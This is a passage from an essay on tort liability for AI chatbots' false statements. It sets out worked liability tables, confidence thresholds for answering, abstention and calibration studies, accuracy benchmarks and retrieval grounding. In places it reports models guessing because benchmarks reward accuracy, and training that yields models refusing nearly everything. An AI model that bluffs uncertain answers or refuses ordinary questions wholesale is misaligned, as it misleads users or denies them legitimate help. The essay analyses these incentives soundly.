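These figures are illustrative. The table gives the results in thousands of dollars, with the best choice in each column in bold. The gain to society is the $500,000 of value minus the cost of the response and the remaining harm. The firm's profit is its $150,000 minus the cost of the response and any damages it pays.

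| Response | Gain to society | Profit, no liability | Profit, strict liability | Profit, negligence with grounding as due care | Profit, strict liability with a disclaimer as complete defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +100 | **+150** | −250 | −250 | −250 |
| Accuracy training | +150 | 0 | −200 | −200 | −200 |
| Grounding | **+220** | +30 | −130 | **+30** | −130 |
| Disclaimer | +115 | +145 | −235 | −235 | **+145** |
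| Refusal | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |

Grounding is best for society, and only one of the four rules leads the firm to choose it.

With no liability, every precaution costs the firm money and brings it no return, so the firm takes none. The people mentioned in the answers bear the full $400,000 of harm.

Under strict liability, the firm would lose money on every response that keeps the service running. Even with grounding, it would spend $120,000 on the system and $160,000 on damages, against revenue of $150,000, so it refuses to provide the service. This is over-deterrence, because liability causes the firm to give up an activity worth more to society than the harm it avoids. Society gains nothing, compared with $100,000 if there were no liability.

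Under negligence the firm chooses grounding because it then owes no damages and keeps $30,000. Shavell notes that courts could instead charge a careless firm only for the harm that due care would have prevented. A firm that did nothing would then pay $240,000 instead of $400,000 and would still lose $90,000, so it would still choose grounding.

But negligence avoids over-deterrence here only if the firm keeps its thin $30,000 margin, and any of three problems would wipe that out. If the court mistakenly required accuracy training instead of grounding, the firm would make nothing and would do just as well by refusing. If courts found a firm that had grounded its answers negligent anyway in more than about 19 percent of cases, its expected profit would turn negative. Legal bills above $30,000 would do the same, and a defamation case that goes through evidence-gathering, as Walters did, can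 easily cost more than that.

The court must also be able to tell real grounding from an imitation. Suppose the firm could spend $20,000 to attach links without checking whether they support the text, leaving $350,000 of harm. If a court accepted the links as due care, the firm would keep $130,000 instead of $30,000. The Munich judges avoided this mistake by comparing Google's summary with the linked pages.

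A disclaimer that works as a complete defense is the firm's most profitable way to escape liability. The firm spends $5,000 and keeps $145,000, while $380,000 of harm remains. The same is true under a negligence rule, because the firm would make only $30,000 by grounding. Judge Cason's ruling did not go that far, since it did not rest on warnings alone. But developers will have less reason to pay for other precautions if courts move closer to treating warnings as sufficient.

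### How much of the value the firm keeps

Strict liability fails in the example because the firm pays for all of the harm but receives only 30 percent of the value. If the firm kept the whole $500,000, its profit under strict liability would equal the gain to society in every row of the table. It would choose grounding, which would earn it $220,000, compared with $150,000 for accuracy training, $115,000 for a disclaimer, $100,000 for doing nothing and $0 for refusing. The firm switches from refusing to grounding when it keeps 56 percent of the value, or $280,000, which covers the cost of grounding and the remaining damages.

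This problem does not arise in the standard model, which assumes that somebody in the market pays for everything the product is worth. In Shavell's version for competitive firms, strict liability raises the price until it covers the expected harm, and buyers who value the product above that price still buy it. The users in the example would have to pay $280,000 in total for answers they value at $500,000. They would be better off paying, but a developer that offers its chatbot free, or competes with free ones, may have no way to charge them.

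Negligence encourages too much activity, because it lets the firm ignore the $160,000 of harm that remains after grounding. This can offset the opposite error, which arises when the firm keeps only part of the benefit and so does too little. If the firm keeps a share s of the benefit, negligence leads to the right amount of activity when s = x* / (x* + p(x*)H). With grounding at $120,000 and remaining harm at $160,000, that share is 120/280, or about 43 percent. A firm that keeps more than this does too much under negligence, while a firm that keeps less does too little under negligence and far too little under strict liability. The choice between the rules therefore depends partly on how much of the benefit the firm keeps, so the better rule for a free chatbot could differ from the better rule for an expensive professional tool with the same error rate.

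### How many harms lead to a claim

The table also assumes that everyone who suffers harm claims for it. If only one harm in twenty leads to a claim and the firm keeps its original $150,000, a strictly liable firm that does nothing expects to pay $20,000 in damages and make a profit of $130,000. It would make $126,000 with a disclaimer and $22,000 with grounding, and would lose $10,000 with accuracy training. The firm therefore does nothing, as it would with no liability. It also does nothing under negligence, because it would make $130,000 that way and only $30,000 by grounding.

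Claims may well be rare. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, observe that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, and that harms spread over many victims are hard to litigate. They conclude that even a perfectly designed tort system would deter too little. False statements about people raise the same problems. Chatbots answer in private, and Holmen learned what ChatGPT had written about him only because he asked it.

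Victims must also find it worth suing. If the $400,000 of harm in the example were one canceled tour, the musician would call a lawyer, but if it were spread over a thousand people at $400 each, hardly any of them would, because a lawsuit costs far more than that. Cost was also Brian Hood's main reason for not suing OpenAI.

Under strict liability, a higher claim rate does not move the firm steadily toward better precautions. While the firm keeps only $150,000, it does nothing if fewer than 25 percent of harms lead to claims. Between 25 and about 38 percent, it adds a disclaimer, which cuts damages by slightly more than it costs. Above 38 percent, it refuses. Grounding is not its best choice at any claim rate. Under negligence, the firm switches to grounding once about 30 percent of harms lead to claims.

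The people who sue are also not a random sample. Suppose the firm can tell which one person in twenty will sue, and that these people account for a twentieth of its revenue. Refusing to answer questions about them costs the firm $7,500 and saves all $20,000 in expected damages. Its profit rises to $142,500, but the other nineteen people face the same risk as before. When few victims sue, liability can therefore reward a developer for blocking the names of those who complain while leaving the error rate unchanged.

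The textbook remedy for missing claims is to raise damages in proportion. If one victim in twenty sues, each one who sues should receive twenty times the harm, which returns the firm's expected liability to the full amount. In the example, this would lead the firm to choose grounding again under negligence, but only refusal under strict liability. Such awards would be hard to obtain under American law. Weil (2024) writes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that punitive damages ordinarily require malice or recklessness, and that courts have been reluctant to award high multiples of the actual loss. Weil wants to loosen those limits for a different reason, to make developers pay for the risk of catastrophes too large for them to compensate.

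### The case for strict liability

Weil, a law professor who works on AI governance and a leading advocate of strict liability for advanced AI, argues that courts applying negligence examine too few of a defendant's choices. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a driver who has run somebody over. The court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. On this view, a developer that has done all the usual testing will escape liability even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail, because the court won't examine the decision to release the system.

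Weil also thinks the law should make developers pay for harm but let them choose their precautions, because they know their own systems better than any judge or regulator. Strict liability gives them a reason to invent better precautions than the established ones that negligence requires. This is a serious advantage of strict liability while nobody has a reliable way to prevent hallucination.

Strict liability encourages developers to create new safety techniques only if they stay in business. Suppose the firm in the example could spend another $50,000 to improve its grounding and cut the remaining harm from $160,000 to $60,000. If it kept all of the value, the improvement would raise its profit under strict liability from $220,000 to $270,000, so the firm would invest. Under negligence, it would gain nothing until courts began to require the new technique. But if it kept only $150,000 of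 the value, it would lose $80,000 under strict liability even with the improvement. It would then refuse to provide the service and have no reason to develop the technique.

In response to the worry about lost innovation, Weil argues that developers and their customers, who would pay higher prices, should be willing to carry on as before unless the expected harm begins to rival the benefits. At that point, society should want them to slow down. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) adds that developers and customers largely capture the benefits of more capable AI, while most of the risk falls on third parties who have no choice about it.

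The second half of that claim fits false statements about strangers well. The first half combines two groups that the example separates. Customers who get $350,000 of value without paying for it do benefit, but the developer doesn't count that gain when it decides whether to keep answering. Weil allows for this, saying that making developers liable for only part of the harm would make sense if full liability destroyed more outside benefit than it prevented outside harm, and if the government lacked a more precise way to reward the benefit. The example meets the first condition, because when the firm moves from grounding to refusal, users lose $350,000 of value they weren't paying for, and the people the answers describe avoid $160,000 of harm.

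### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends the negligence rule on the ground that strict liability makes a firm bear all the costs of its activity even when it receives only part of the benefits. The problem is worse for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, because they have so many uses that developers can't charge for all of them.

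Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever a user harms himself with the information, it may rationally make the model "clam up far more often than is desirable". If it must pay only when its decision to provide the information was unjustified, its interest matches society's. Similarly, a developer might sell to companies and avoid ordinary consumers, some of whom are mentally ill, because consumers would bring more liability for the same profit. Ramakrishnan also thinks liability has probably driven highly valuable vaccines off the market or reduced their production.

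An old reply is that a business that can't pay for the damage it does should close, and an English court said roughly this about dangerous machines in 1880. The principle is fair when the business's revenue reflects its full value to society, but the example shows how it goes wrong when revenue is much smaller than that value.

A better reply is that the government should keep strict liability and subsidize the benefits. Both Shavell and Weil recommend this, and Weil calls the alternative, in which developers escape paying for some of their harm, a "poorly targeted implicit subsidy". Ramakrishnan answers that a subsidy to the developer as a whole won't change how its model behaves. With a flat grant of $350,000, equal to the value its users don't pay for, the firm in the example would have $220,000 under strict liability if it grounded its answers and $350,000 if it refused, so it would refuse.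 A grant paid only for useful answers would work, since the firm would have $220,000 with grounding and nothing without it. But the government would have to know which answers were useful, topic by topic, and nobody has designed a scheme that could do this.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether negligence covers the decision to release a product. Ramakrishnan argues that courts do consider that decision, and cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury would hardly excuse a developer whose model urged a child to commit suicide on the ground that nobody could have prevented it. Ramakrishnan's view seems right for deaths, but for false statements the best evidence so far favors Weil's description of the law, since Judge Cason refused to treat the release of ChatGPT as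 negligent in itself.

Ramakrishnan concedes that negligence can also deter too much, because courts make errors and lawsuits are expensive, and proposes that judges dismiss weak claims early. Under negligence, they can do this by ruling that the defendant owed no duty or plainly did not breach it. Early dismissal would protect the firm's thin $30,000 margin in the example, but it would also reduce the number of claims that succeed. If few victims already bring claims, the firm may go back to doing nothing.

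### Where the two sides come closer

The positions differ less on ordinary false answers than their labels suggest. Weil draws comparisons with dynamite and pet tigers and is mainly concerned with catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from an organization that campaigns on AI risk, would impose strict liability on frontier developers only for catastrophic harm, such as help with a biological weapon. It would not cover a search summary that falsely says someone was convicted of a crime.

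Ramakrishnan would make fault easier to prove when a false answer is blatant. If a medical chatbot gives a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, the patient should have to prove negligence, because making the developer pay for every such mistake would discourage useful medical chatbots. If the chatbot instead makes up plainly inaccurate information, that malfunction is strong evidence that the developer either failed to test for a serious risk or knew about it and released the system anyway. The judge could then let the jury find negligence without further proof, or require the developer to prove that it was careful.

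Under the stronger version, OpenAI would have had to prove that it took ordinary care, and Walters's lack of evidence on that point would not have decided the matter. In the worked example, the firm could still avoid damages by showing that it grounded its answers, so grounding would remain its most profitable choice, though the cost of proving it would reduce the profit. A court would have to decide what counts as a malfunction. For systems that cite sources, one workable answer is the Munich test of whether the linked pages support the sentence.

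Sarel finds no consensus on which rule is better and treats the choice as a set of tradeoffs, in which strict liability better regulates the developer's level of activity and negligence better encourages users to take care. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue against a single rule and would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation depending on the use of AI and the harm. Their approach makes sense because developers keep different shares of the value their products create. A company that sells a research tool to law firms can raise its price to cover its errors, so strict liability is less likely to make it withdraw the tool. The developer of a free chatbot that millions of people ask about their neighbors has much less room to do that, and would lose very little by refusing such questions.

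## Accuracy training and answering only when confident

The worked example treated accuracy training as something a firm either buys or doesn't. A developer also chooses how confident its system must be before it answers a question. Liability affects that choice directly, because the developer can have to pay damages for wrong answers.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues compare a language model to a student taking an exam. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and a blank earn nothing, a student with a 10 percent chance of being right should guess, because a guess is worth 0.1 points on average and a blank is worth none. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, award points this way. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real users on a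 ten-point scale, and under its instructions "I don't know" could score below a fair answer containing factual errors.

Developers choose training data, algorithms and finished models partly by accuracy scores, which tends to favor models that guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and declined 63.2 percent. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

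The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The tester picks a confidence level t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, which is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. If a model with probability c of being right answers, its expected score is c − (1−c)t/(1−t) = (c−t)/(1−t), so answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only when c is above t. Some human exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have used penalties like this to discourage guessing.

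Stating the penalty for wrong answers also separates what a model knows from how cautious it is. Kalai and colleagues found that when the question said only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer and got 21.8 percent right, slightly more than o4-mini. With its usual caution, it had given about 6 fewer correct answers per 100 questions and 56 fewer wrong ones.

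### Damages as a penalty for errors

Damages can work like the exam penalty. Suppose a correct answer brings a benefit b, a wrong one does harm L, and declining does neither. A system that answers with confidence c produces an expected gain of cb − (1−c)L, which is positive when c is greater than L/(L+b). With b = 1 and L = 3, the system should answer when it is more than 75 percent confident.

A firm applies the same formula to its own revenue and damages. If it keeps 0.3 of the benefit and pays for all of the harm, its threshold is 3/(3 + 0.3), or 0.91. It therefore declines every question when its confidence is between 0.75 and 0.91. At a confidence of 0.85, for example, an answer is worth 0.40 to society but loses the firm about 0.20. This is a milder form of the over-deterrence in the worked example, where the firm closed the whole service.

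| Who decides | Benefit it counts | Harm it counts | Answers above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Firm that pays for all harm | 0.3 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Firm that pays for one harm in twenty | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Firm that pays for none | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

When few victims claim damages, the firm sets its confidence threshold too low and answers questions it will probably get wrong. The threshold is right when the share of harm the firm pays for equals the share of benefit it keeps, which here means that 30 percent of harms lead to damages. No tort rule is designed to make the two shares equal, so they would match only by chance.

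A negligence rule could produce the right threshold without relying on luck. If a court treated answering with confidence below 0.75 as careless, the firm would keep its revenue from answers above that level and owe nothing for errors. Below it, the firm would owe 3 for each error, so it would decline to answer. But the court would have to know how confident the system was when it answered.

Liability has an advantage over any exam penalty because courts assess harm case by case, after the fact. The right confidence threshold for answering depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less damage than a wrong figure for how much weight an elevator can carry. With b = 1, a harm of 0.1 justifies answering at 9 percent confidence, while a harm of 99 requires 99 percent. In their 2025 paper, they considered it impractical to build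 real harms into a test, since harm varies with the question, the application and the user. Damages could in principle teach a developer to require far more confidence before describing someone's criminal record than before giving a film's release date, but there have been hardly any awards so far for developers to learn from.

### Why confidence has to be accurate

All of this assumes that the system is calibrated, meaning that it is right about as often as its confidence implies. For example, about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence should be correct.

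The threshold rule fails badly without calibration. If a system reports 90 percent confidence on answers of which only 60 percent are right, every answer clears the 0.75 threshold. Each answer then brings 0.6 of expected benefit and 1.2 of expected harm, for an average net harm of 0.6. A developer who follows the rule exactly therefore does more harm than if the system had not answered.

Calibration isn't enough either, because the developer also needs the system to distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. A system that gets 60 percent of questions right and reports 60 percent confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but with a harm of 3 it should answer none of them.

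In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) and stated the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

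Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested how much calibration improves a model's decisions about when to answer. They had Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, answer 2,000 trivia questions and rate the chance that each answer was correct. The system showed an answer only if its rating exceeded a threshold, set at 0.65 in one test and 0.85 in another. With the raw ratings, it answered 71.0 percent of questions and got 35.7 percent of those wrong, which was worse than not answering at all at those thresholds. The team then calibrated the ratings to match how often the model had been right on 500 other questions. At the 0.65 threshold, the system now answered 20.2 percent of questions and got 23.0 percent of those wrong, which was slightly better than not answering. It withheld most answers because the ratings didn't separate right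 answers from wrong ones well enough. At the 0.85 threshold, it answered only two of the 2,000 questions.

### Raising the threshold or improving the model

A developer can reduce false answers by raising the confidence threshold for answering. This takes little more than changing a setting, but the system then withholds some correct answers along with wrong ones. Better training can reduce errors without that loss, by making the system's answers more accurate or its confidence estimates more reliable. Outsiders may not be able to tell the two methods apart, since both lower the error rate.

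Kalai and colleagues tested a filter that acts like a higher confidence threshold. The model answers each question twice and declines to respond if the answers disagree. On SimpleQA, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28 to 9 per 100 questions, but its correct answers fell from 71 to 61. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44 to 14 and its correct ones from 49 to 42. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the filter would change Gemini 3 Pro from harmful on balance to useful. A developer that looks only at accuracy would leave the filter out because it reduces the number of correct answers.

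Terven's team also trained a better selector for deciding which questions to answer. They had Qwen3-14B produce 8,000 answers to 2,000 training questions, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained a small add-on to predict the mark from the question and answer. With this selector, the system answered 30.9 percent of the test questions instead of 20.2 percent, and its error rate among those answers fell from 23.0 to 14.5 percent. Training the add-on three times took less than two hours on one machine, which makes it a low-burden precaution under the Hand formula, at least for trivia.

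The selector was less useful on a second set of questions. It improved on the adjusted ratings by about as much as before, but it still got 43.0 percent of its answers wrong and on average did worse than a system that never answered. The team had matched its ratings to results on the first set, and those ratings were too optimistic for the second.

Developers can also try to train the model itself to decline. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. A simple scheme gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and something in between for declining. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that this can easily go wrong. They first tested the scheme on a small program that could solve a maze, retreat to a safe square (the equivalent of declining), or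 fail. When retreating earned 0.4, both of the standard training methods they tried soon produced a program that retreated every time. When it earned 0.1, the program almost never retreated.

The training signal weakens as one outcome becomes dominant. A model that declines to answer almost every time produces hardly any correct answers to learn from, so nothing in training pushes it to answer more often. A developer that responds to liability by penalizing errors more heavily in training could therefore unintentionally produce a model that refuses nearly everything.

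Arora and colleagues trained small language models on mathematics problems to maximize (1−c) log P(correct) + c log P(not wrong) instead of the average reward, where a higher c puts more weight on avoiding wrong answers. The logarithm falls steeply as the chance of a correct answer approaches zero, so the models always have some incentive to attempt an answer. The training covered five levels of caution, with instructions ranging from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On problems from the AIME, an American high school competition, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1 to 8.9 percent and lowered the share of correct answers by only 3.1 percentage points.

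That is a far better trade than a higher threshold usually offers, but the model was still not cautious enough for serious harms. The error rate of 79.1 percent means that it could have solved at most 20.9 percent of the problems at the start, and so at most 17.8 percent afterward. At least a third of its remaining answers were wrong, and with a harm of 3 it would do better not to answer at all. This is probably partly because the new objective doesn't enforce a strict threshold. Even under the most cautious setting, the best policy for a problem the model would get right half the time is to attempt it 40 percent of the time.

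Other teams have changed the reward instead. *KARL* (2026) also found that a fixed reward for declining falls short. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents, models that look things up before answering, with a separate reward for each question. If the model previously had a probability p of answering correctly, declining earns a reward of 1 − p, so answering has the higher expected reward only when p is above one half. That threshold is right when an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, but it would be much too low for a question about somebody's criminal record. Terven's team tried a dozen reinforcement learning runs of their own, and the results varied with the random starting point.

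Models already contain some of the information a developer needs to make them answer only when confident. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open models on questions, many of which had no available answer. Signals inside the models distinguished these questions from the others reasonably well, yet the models leaned toward answering 27 percent of them, ranging from 11 percent for the best model to 41 percent for the worst. The parts of the network that favor declining tend to act late and too weakly to reverse an earlier push toward answering. A small add-on that read these signals made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models alone, and it declined answerable questions 2.5 times less often.

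Results like this matter for the design test that New York University's clinic proposed in Walters, which asks whether an available alternative would have reduced hallucinations without spoiling the product. A claimant could now point to published methods, some of them inexpensive. The developer would answer, fairly, that most have been shown to work only on small models and narrow question sets.

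### How often leading models are wrong

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, is the closest thing to a current ranking of AI models on accuracy and on answering only when confident. It asks hard factual questions in business, health, law, science, software and the humanities, and scores each model by subtracting its percentage of wrong answers from its percentage of correct ones. Declining to answer neither adds nor subtracts points. In the version launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent, but scores 46, which implies that it gets about 22 percent of questions wrong.

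The table shows both models' results per 100 questions, rounded. The last two columns use the earlier assumptions that each correct answer brings a benefit of 1, each wrong answer causes a harm of 3, and the firm keeps 0.3 of the benefit and pays for all of the harm.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Gain to society | Gain to firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | +2 | −46 |
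| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | +45 | +4 |

Claude Fable 5.1 is more useful if errors are nearly harmless, but Gemini 4 Carbon is better for society once the harm from a wrong answer exceeds about half the value of a correct one. A strictly liable firm with these margins would lose heavily on Claude Fable 5.1 and barely break even on Gemini 4 Carbon. These error rates are higher than what ordinary users see, because Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy for current models.

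Progress has been fast. When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) launched in November, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported soon afterward that Gemini 3 Pro had taken the lead with 13 points, against 4.8 for the runner-up, mainly because it knew more. The best score is now 54, on a harder set of questions, and the top model leads because it declines to answer more often than its most accurate rival.

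### What a judge can measure

A judge reading a false accusation can't tell whether the system was 30 or 95 percent confident in it. The developer's effort is nearly as hard to assess, even with full access to its records, because spending is a poor guide to results. Using much the same training scheme, Arora's team got a useless program at one setting and a partly useful one at another.

Error and abstention rates are much easier to establish, by testing the product or looking up a published score. A developer could cheat by training its model on the answers to published questions, but Artificial Analysis also keeps some questions private. Across 86 models, average scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

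Which effort this rewards depends on which number the court uses. If the court looks only at wrong answers, the developer's cheapest response is to raise the confidence threshold for answering. If it looks only at accuracy, the developer does best by letting the model guess. If it looks at both correct and wrong answers, the developer has a reason to pay for training, because only training improves both. The court could also test a model at several stated penalties for errors, as Kalai and colleagues suggest, to see whether it becomes more cautious as the penalty rises. They acknowledge that real users rarely say how serious an error would be, so a model could pass such a test and still guess in ordinary conversation.

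Public scores would also have changed the argument in Walters, where nobody disputed the claim that OpenAI's efforts were "industry-leading". A claimant can now show that a rival model gives a quarter as many wrong answers to the same questions. The defendant can reply that its own model gives more correct ones, and the judge would then have to decide how to weigh correct answers against errors.

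A good benchmark score is weaker evidence when the falsehood concerns a private person. AA-Omniscience tests professional knowledge, and none of its questions resemble asking whether a particular fiddler has a criminal record. Terven's selector scored worse than never answering would have when it moved from one set of trivia questions to another, so a system that performs well on law and medicine may still be badly overconfident about private people. A standard of care based on benchmark scores would push developers to spend more on the subjects the benchmarks cover.

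### Customers

Liability probably explains little of the past year's improvement. The best score rose from 13 to 54 during a period when no court is known to have awarded damages for a false answer. Developers may have been preparing for future lawsuits, but customers who wanted correct answers gave them a more immediate reason to improve. Artificial Analysis describes hallucination as a barrier to using models in practice, and companies can compare models' scores before they buy.

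Lost business enters the threshold formula the same way damages do. If every wrong answer costs the developer 0.9 in lost business and it keeps 0.3 of the benefit of each correct one, its threshold is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75, which is the right level even without liability. Customers also dislike refusals, and if each refusal costs the developer 0.1, the threshold drops to 0.67. A developer that sells a research tool to a law firm may well lose business on this scale when the tool invents a case, because the law firm's own lawyers face the consequences.

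A developer usually loses no business when its system makes a false statement about a stranger, so liability may be the only thing that makes the error expensive. Accuracy training also helps strangers least, because the training text contains so little about them. Kalai and colleagues note that no model could work out the answers to some questions. However well the developer trains it, the system can avoid inventing things about such a person only by declining to answer or by looking the facts up.

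## Grounding answers in sources

In retrieval-augmented generation, an AI system looks facts up by searching for documents and picking passages from them, then writes an answer and attaches links. Some systems also check the answer against the linked pages. A false statement can enter at every step.

### Where each step fails

Search programs usually match either the words of a question or its meaning. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) compared eight legal question-answering systems built from two search methods and four language models, and found that the search method affected how many errors reached the answer. On questions about a civil code, GPT-5 made at least one unsupported claim in 8 percent of its answers when the search matched words and in 22 percent when it matched meaning. The older GPT-4 did so in 16 percent of its answers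 when the search matched words and in 10 percent when it matched meaning. No search method was best for every model, so a developer has to test each combination.

Questions about people add the risk that the system finds the wrong person. A search for a name returns pages about different people who share it, and a system that doesn't separate them can put one man's conviction in another's biography. MacIsaac says this happened to him.

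The system then splits the documents into short passages and gives the model the most relevant ones. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, a passage can be on the right topic without containing the answer, documents can contradict each other, and models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input. A model that can't find the fact it needs may make one up.

While writing, the model can merge passages into a claim that appears in no source, as Google's overview did in the case of the Munich publisher. The question can also introduce the error. Das and colleagues found high error rates on questions with a false premise, such as why a neighbor went to prison when he never did.

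*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a cited source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the user's purpose. An ordinary list of links often shows only that the sources exist.

Software checks an answer by splitting it into individual factual claims and comparing each one with the cited text. If a developer skips this step, the answer will look the same to the user.

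### How far retrieval reduces errors

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured how web search affected models' answers to difficult questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. They told the models to cite sources, asked two follow-up questions in each conversation, and used an automatic checker that opened the cited documents. A claim failed if its source was wrong or did not support it. For programming, the checker judged whole answers and looked for invented software packages and functions. The table gives the percentage that failed.

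| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved one model's failures and cut the other's by less than a third. It did not improve GPT-5.2's legal answers. The team chose questions that are hard for models, so the failure rates are much higher than in everyday use.

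Search reduced wrong references much more than it reduced unsupported claims. On research papers, it cut GPT-5.2's wrong references from 28.1 to 6.4 percent of claims, but the cited source still failed to support 51.6 percent. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures after search were 7.0 and 29.5 percent. Unsupported claims remained common partly because many papers are PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A reader who clicks on a link will therefore usually find a real document, but it may not support the claim.

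### How often links support the text

Liu, Zhang and Liang audited search assistants in 2023 and found that citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of sentences. Recent results are better, though they vary with the method.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. They collected 7,583 overviews, split them into claims, and had a language model compare 98,020 claims with the full text of the cited pages. The cited pages did not support 11.0 percent of these claims. For 7.0 percent of the claims, no cited page mentioned the claim, for 2.7 percent a cited page contradicted it, and for 1.4 percent the cited pages disagreed with each other. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

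The true rate of unsupported claims is probably lower than 11 percent, because the team did not read cited social media posts. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Health had the lowest rate of any topic, at 5.2 percent. Citing more credible websites did little to make the overviews more faithful, so a developer can't solve the problem just by choosing better sources.

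Oumi tested AI Overviews at the request of the New York Times and found that the sources supported only 67 percent of claims. It used more than 4,000 difficult factual questions, whereas half of Xu's searches were about sports. It also compared each claim with only the fragment of the page that Google's link pointed to, so it could miss support elsewhere on the page. Google objected that the questions were unrepresentative and that some of the reference answers were wrong. Oumi sells tools for building automatic checkers, so it benefits from a bad result. Xu's figure is the better guide to ordinary searches, while Oumi's is the better guide to what users find when they follow the link to the highlighted sentence.

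A low error rate per claim can still mean many flawed answers. In Das's comparison, the best system for data protection law left only 1.5 percent of its claims unsupported, but it made about 18 claims per answer, and 20 percent of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim. Developers may quote the 1.5 percent figure, but one damaging claim is enough for a lawsuit.

Commercial legal products have had similar trouble. Das and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which legal research tools with retrieval answered about one query in six incorrectly. *SoK* reports rates of up to 33 percent, contrary to the vendors' claims. In medicine, *When fluency outpaces provenance* describes a test called SourceCheckup, in which sources with valid links did not always fully support the answer, even when the model used retrieval.

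### Why the law might reward quotation

Henderson and colleagues argue that whether American law protects a developer may depend on how its system produces text. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google from liability for the short extracts under its search results, because the text came entirely from the linked pages. A system that only quotes its sources would produce text much like those extracts, so it would probably have the same immunity. A system that writes from its training alone is the least likely to have it. A system that retrieves sources and rewrites them falls in between, because its answers can contain claims found in none of the sources.

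The immunity therefore gives developers a reason to have their systems quote sources. A system that only quotes can't make up a crime that its source doesn't mention, and if a quoted article is false, the person it harms can still sue whoever wrote it.

But Henderson and colleagues warn that rewarding quotation can also discourage useful work. A developer that copies a dangerous passage word for word may keep its immunity, while one that trains its model to leave the passage out may lose it, because the result is more clearly the developer's own writing. Copyright law, by contrast, discourages quotation, because a developer's fair use defense weakens as its system depends more on particular passages.

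Quoting can also mislead. Google once answered a search for what to do during a seizure with a list that a medical website had given as things not to do. Henderson and colleagues think courts would be less willing to grant immunity in such a case, because the harm came from how Google presented the words.

They oppose both a rule that Section 230 always covers generative AI and a rule that it never does. They also propose a broad reading of a separate part of Section 230, which protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. They argue that a developer that would not otherwise be liable should not become liable because it tried to remove falsehoods. That would remove one penalty for intervening, but it still wouldn't give a developer a reason to check a claim that no one has complained about.

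### Links, quotations and summaries compared

| Design | Usefulness | Typical errors | American exposure | German exposure |
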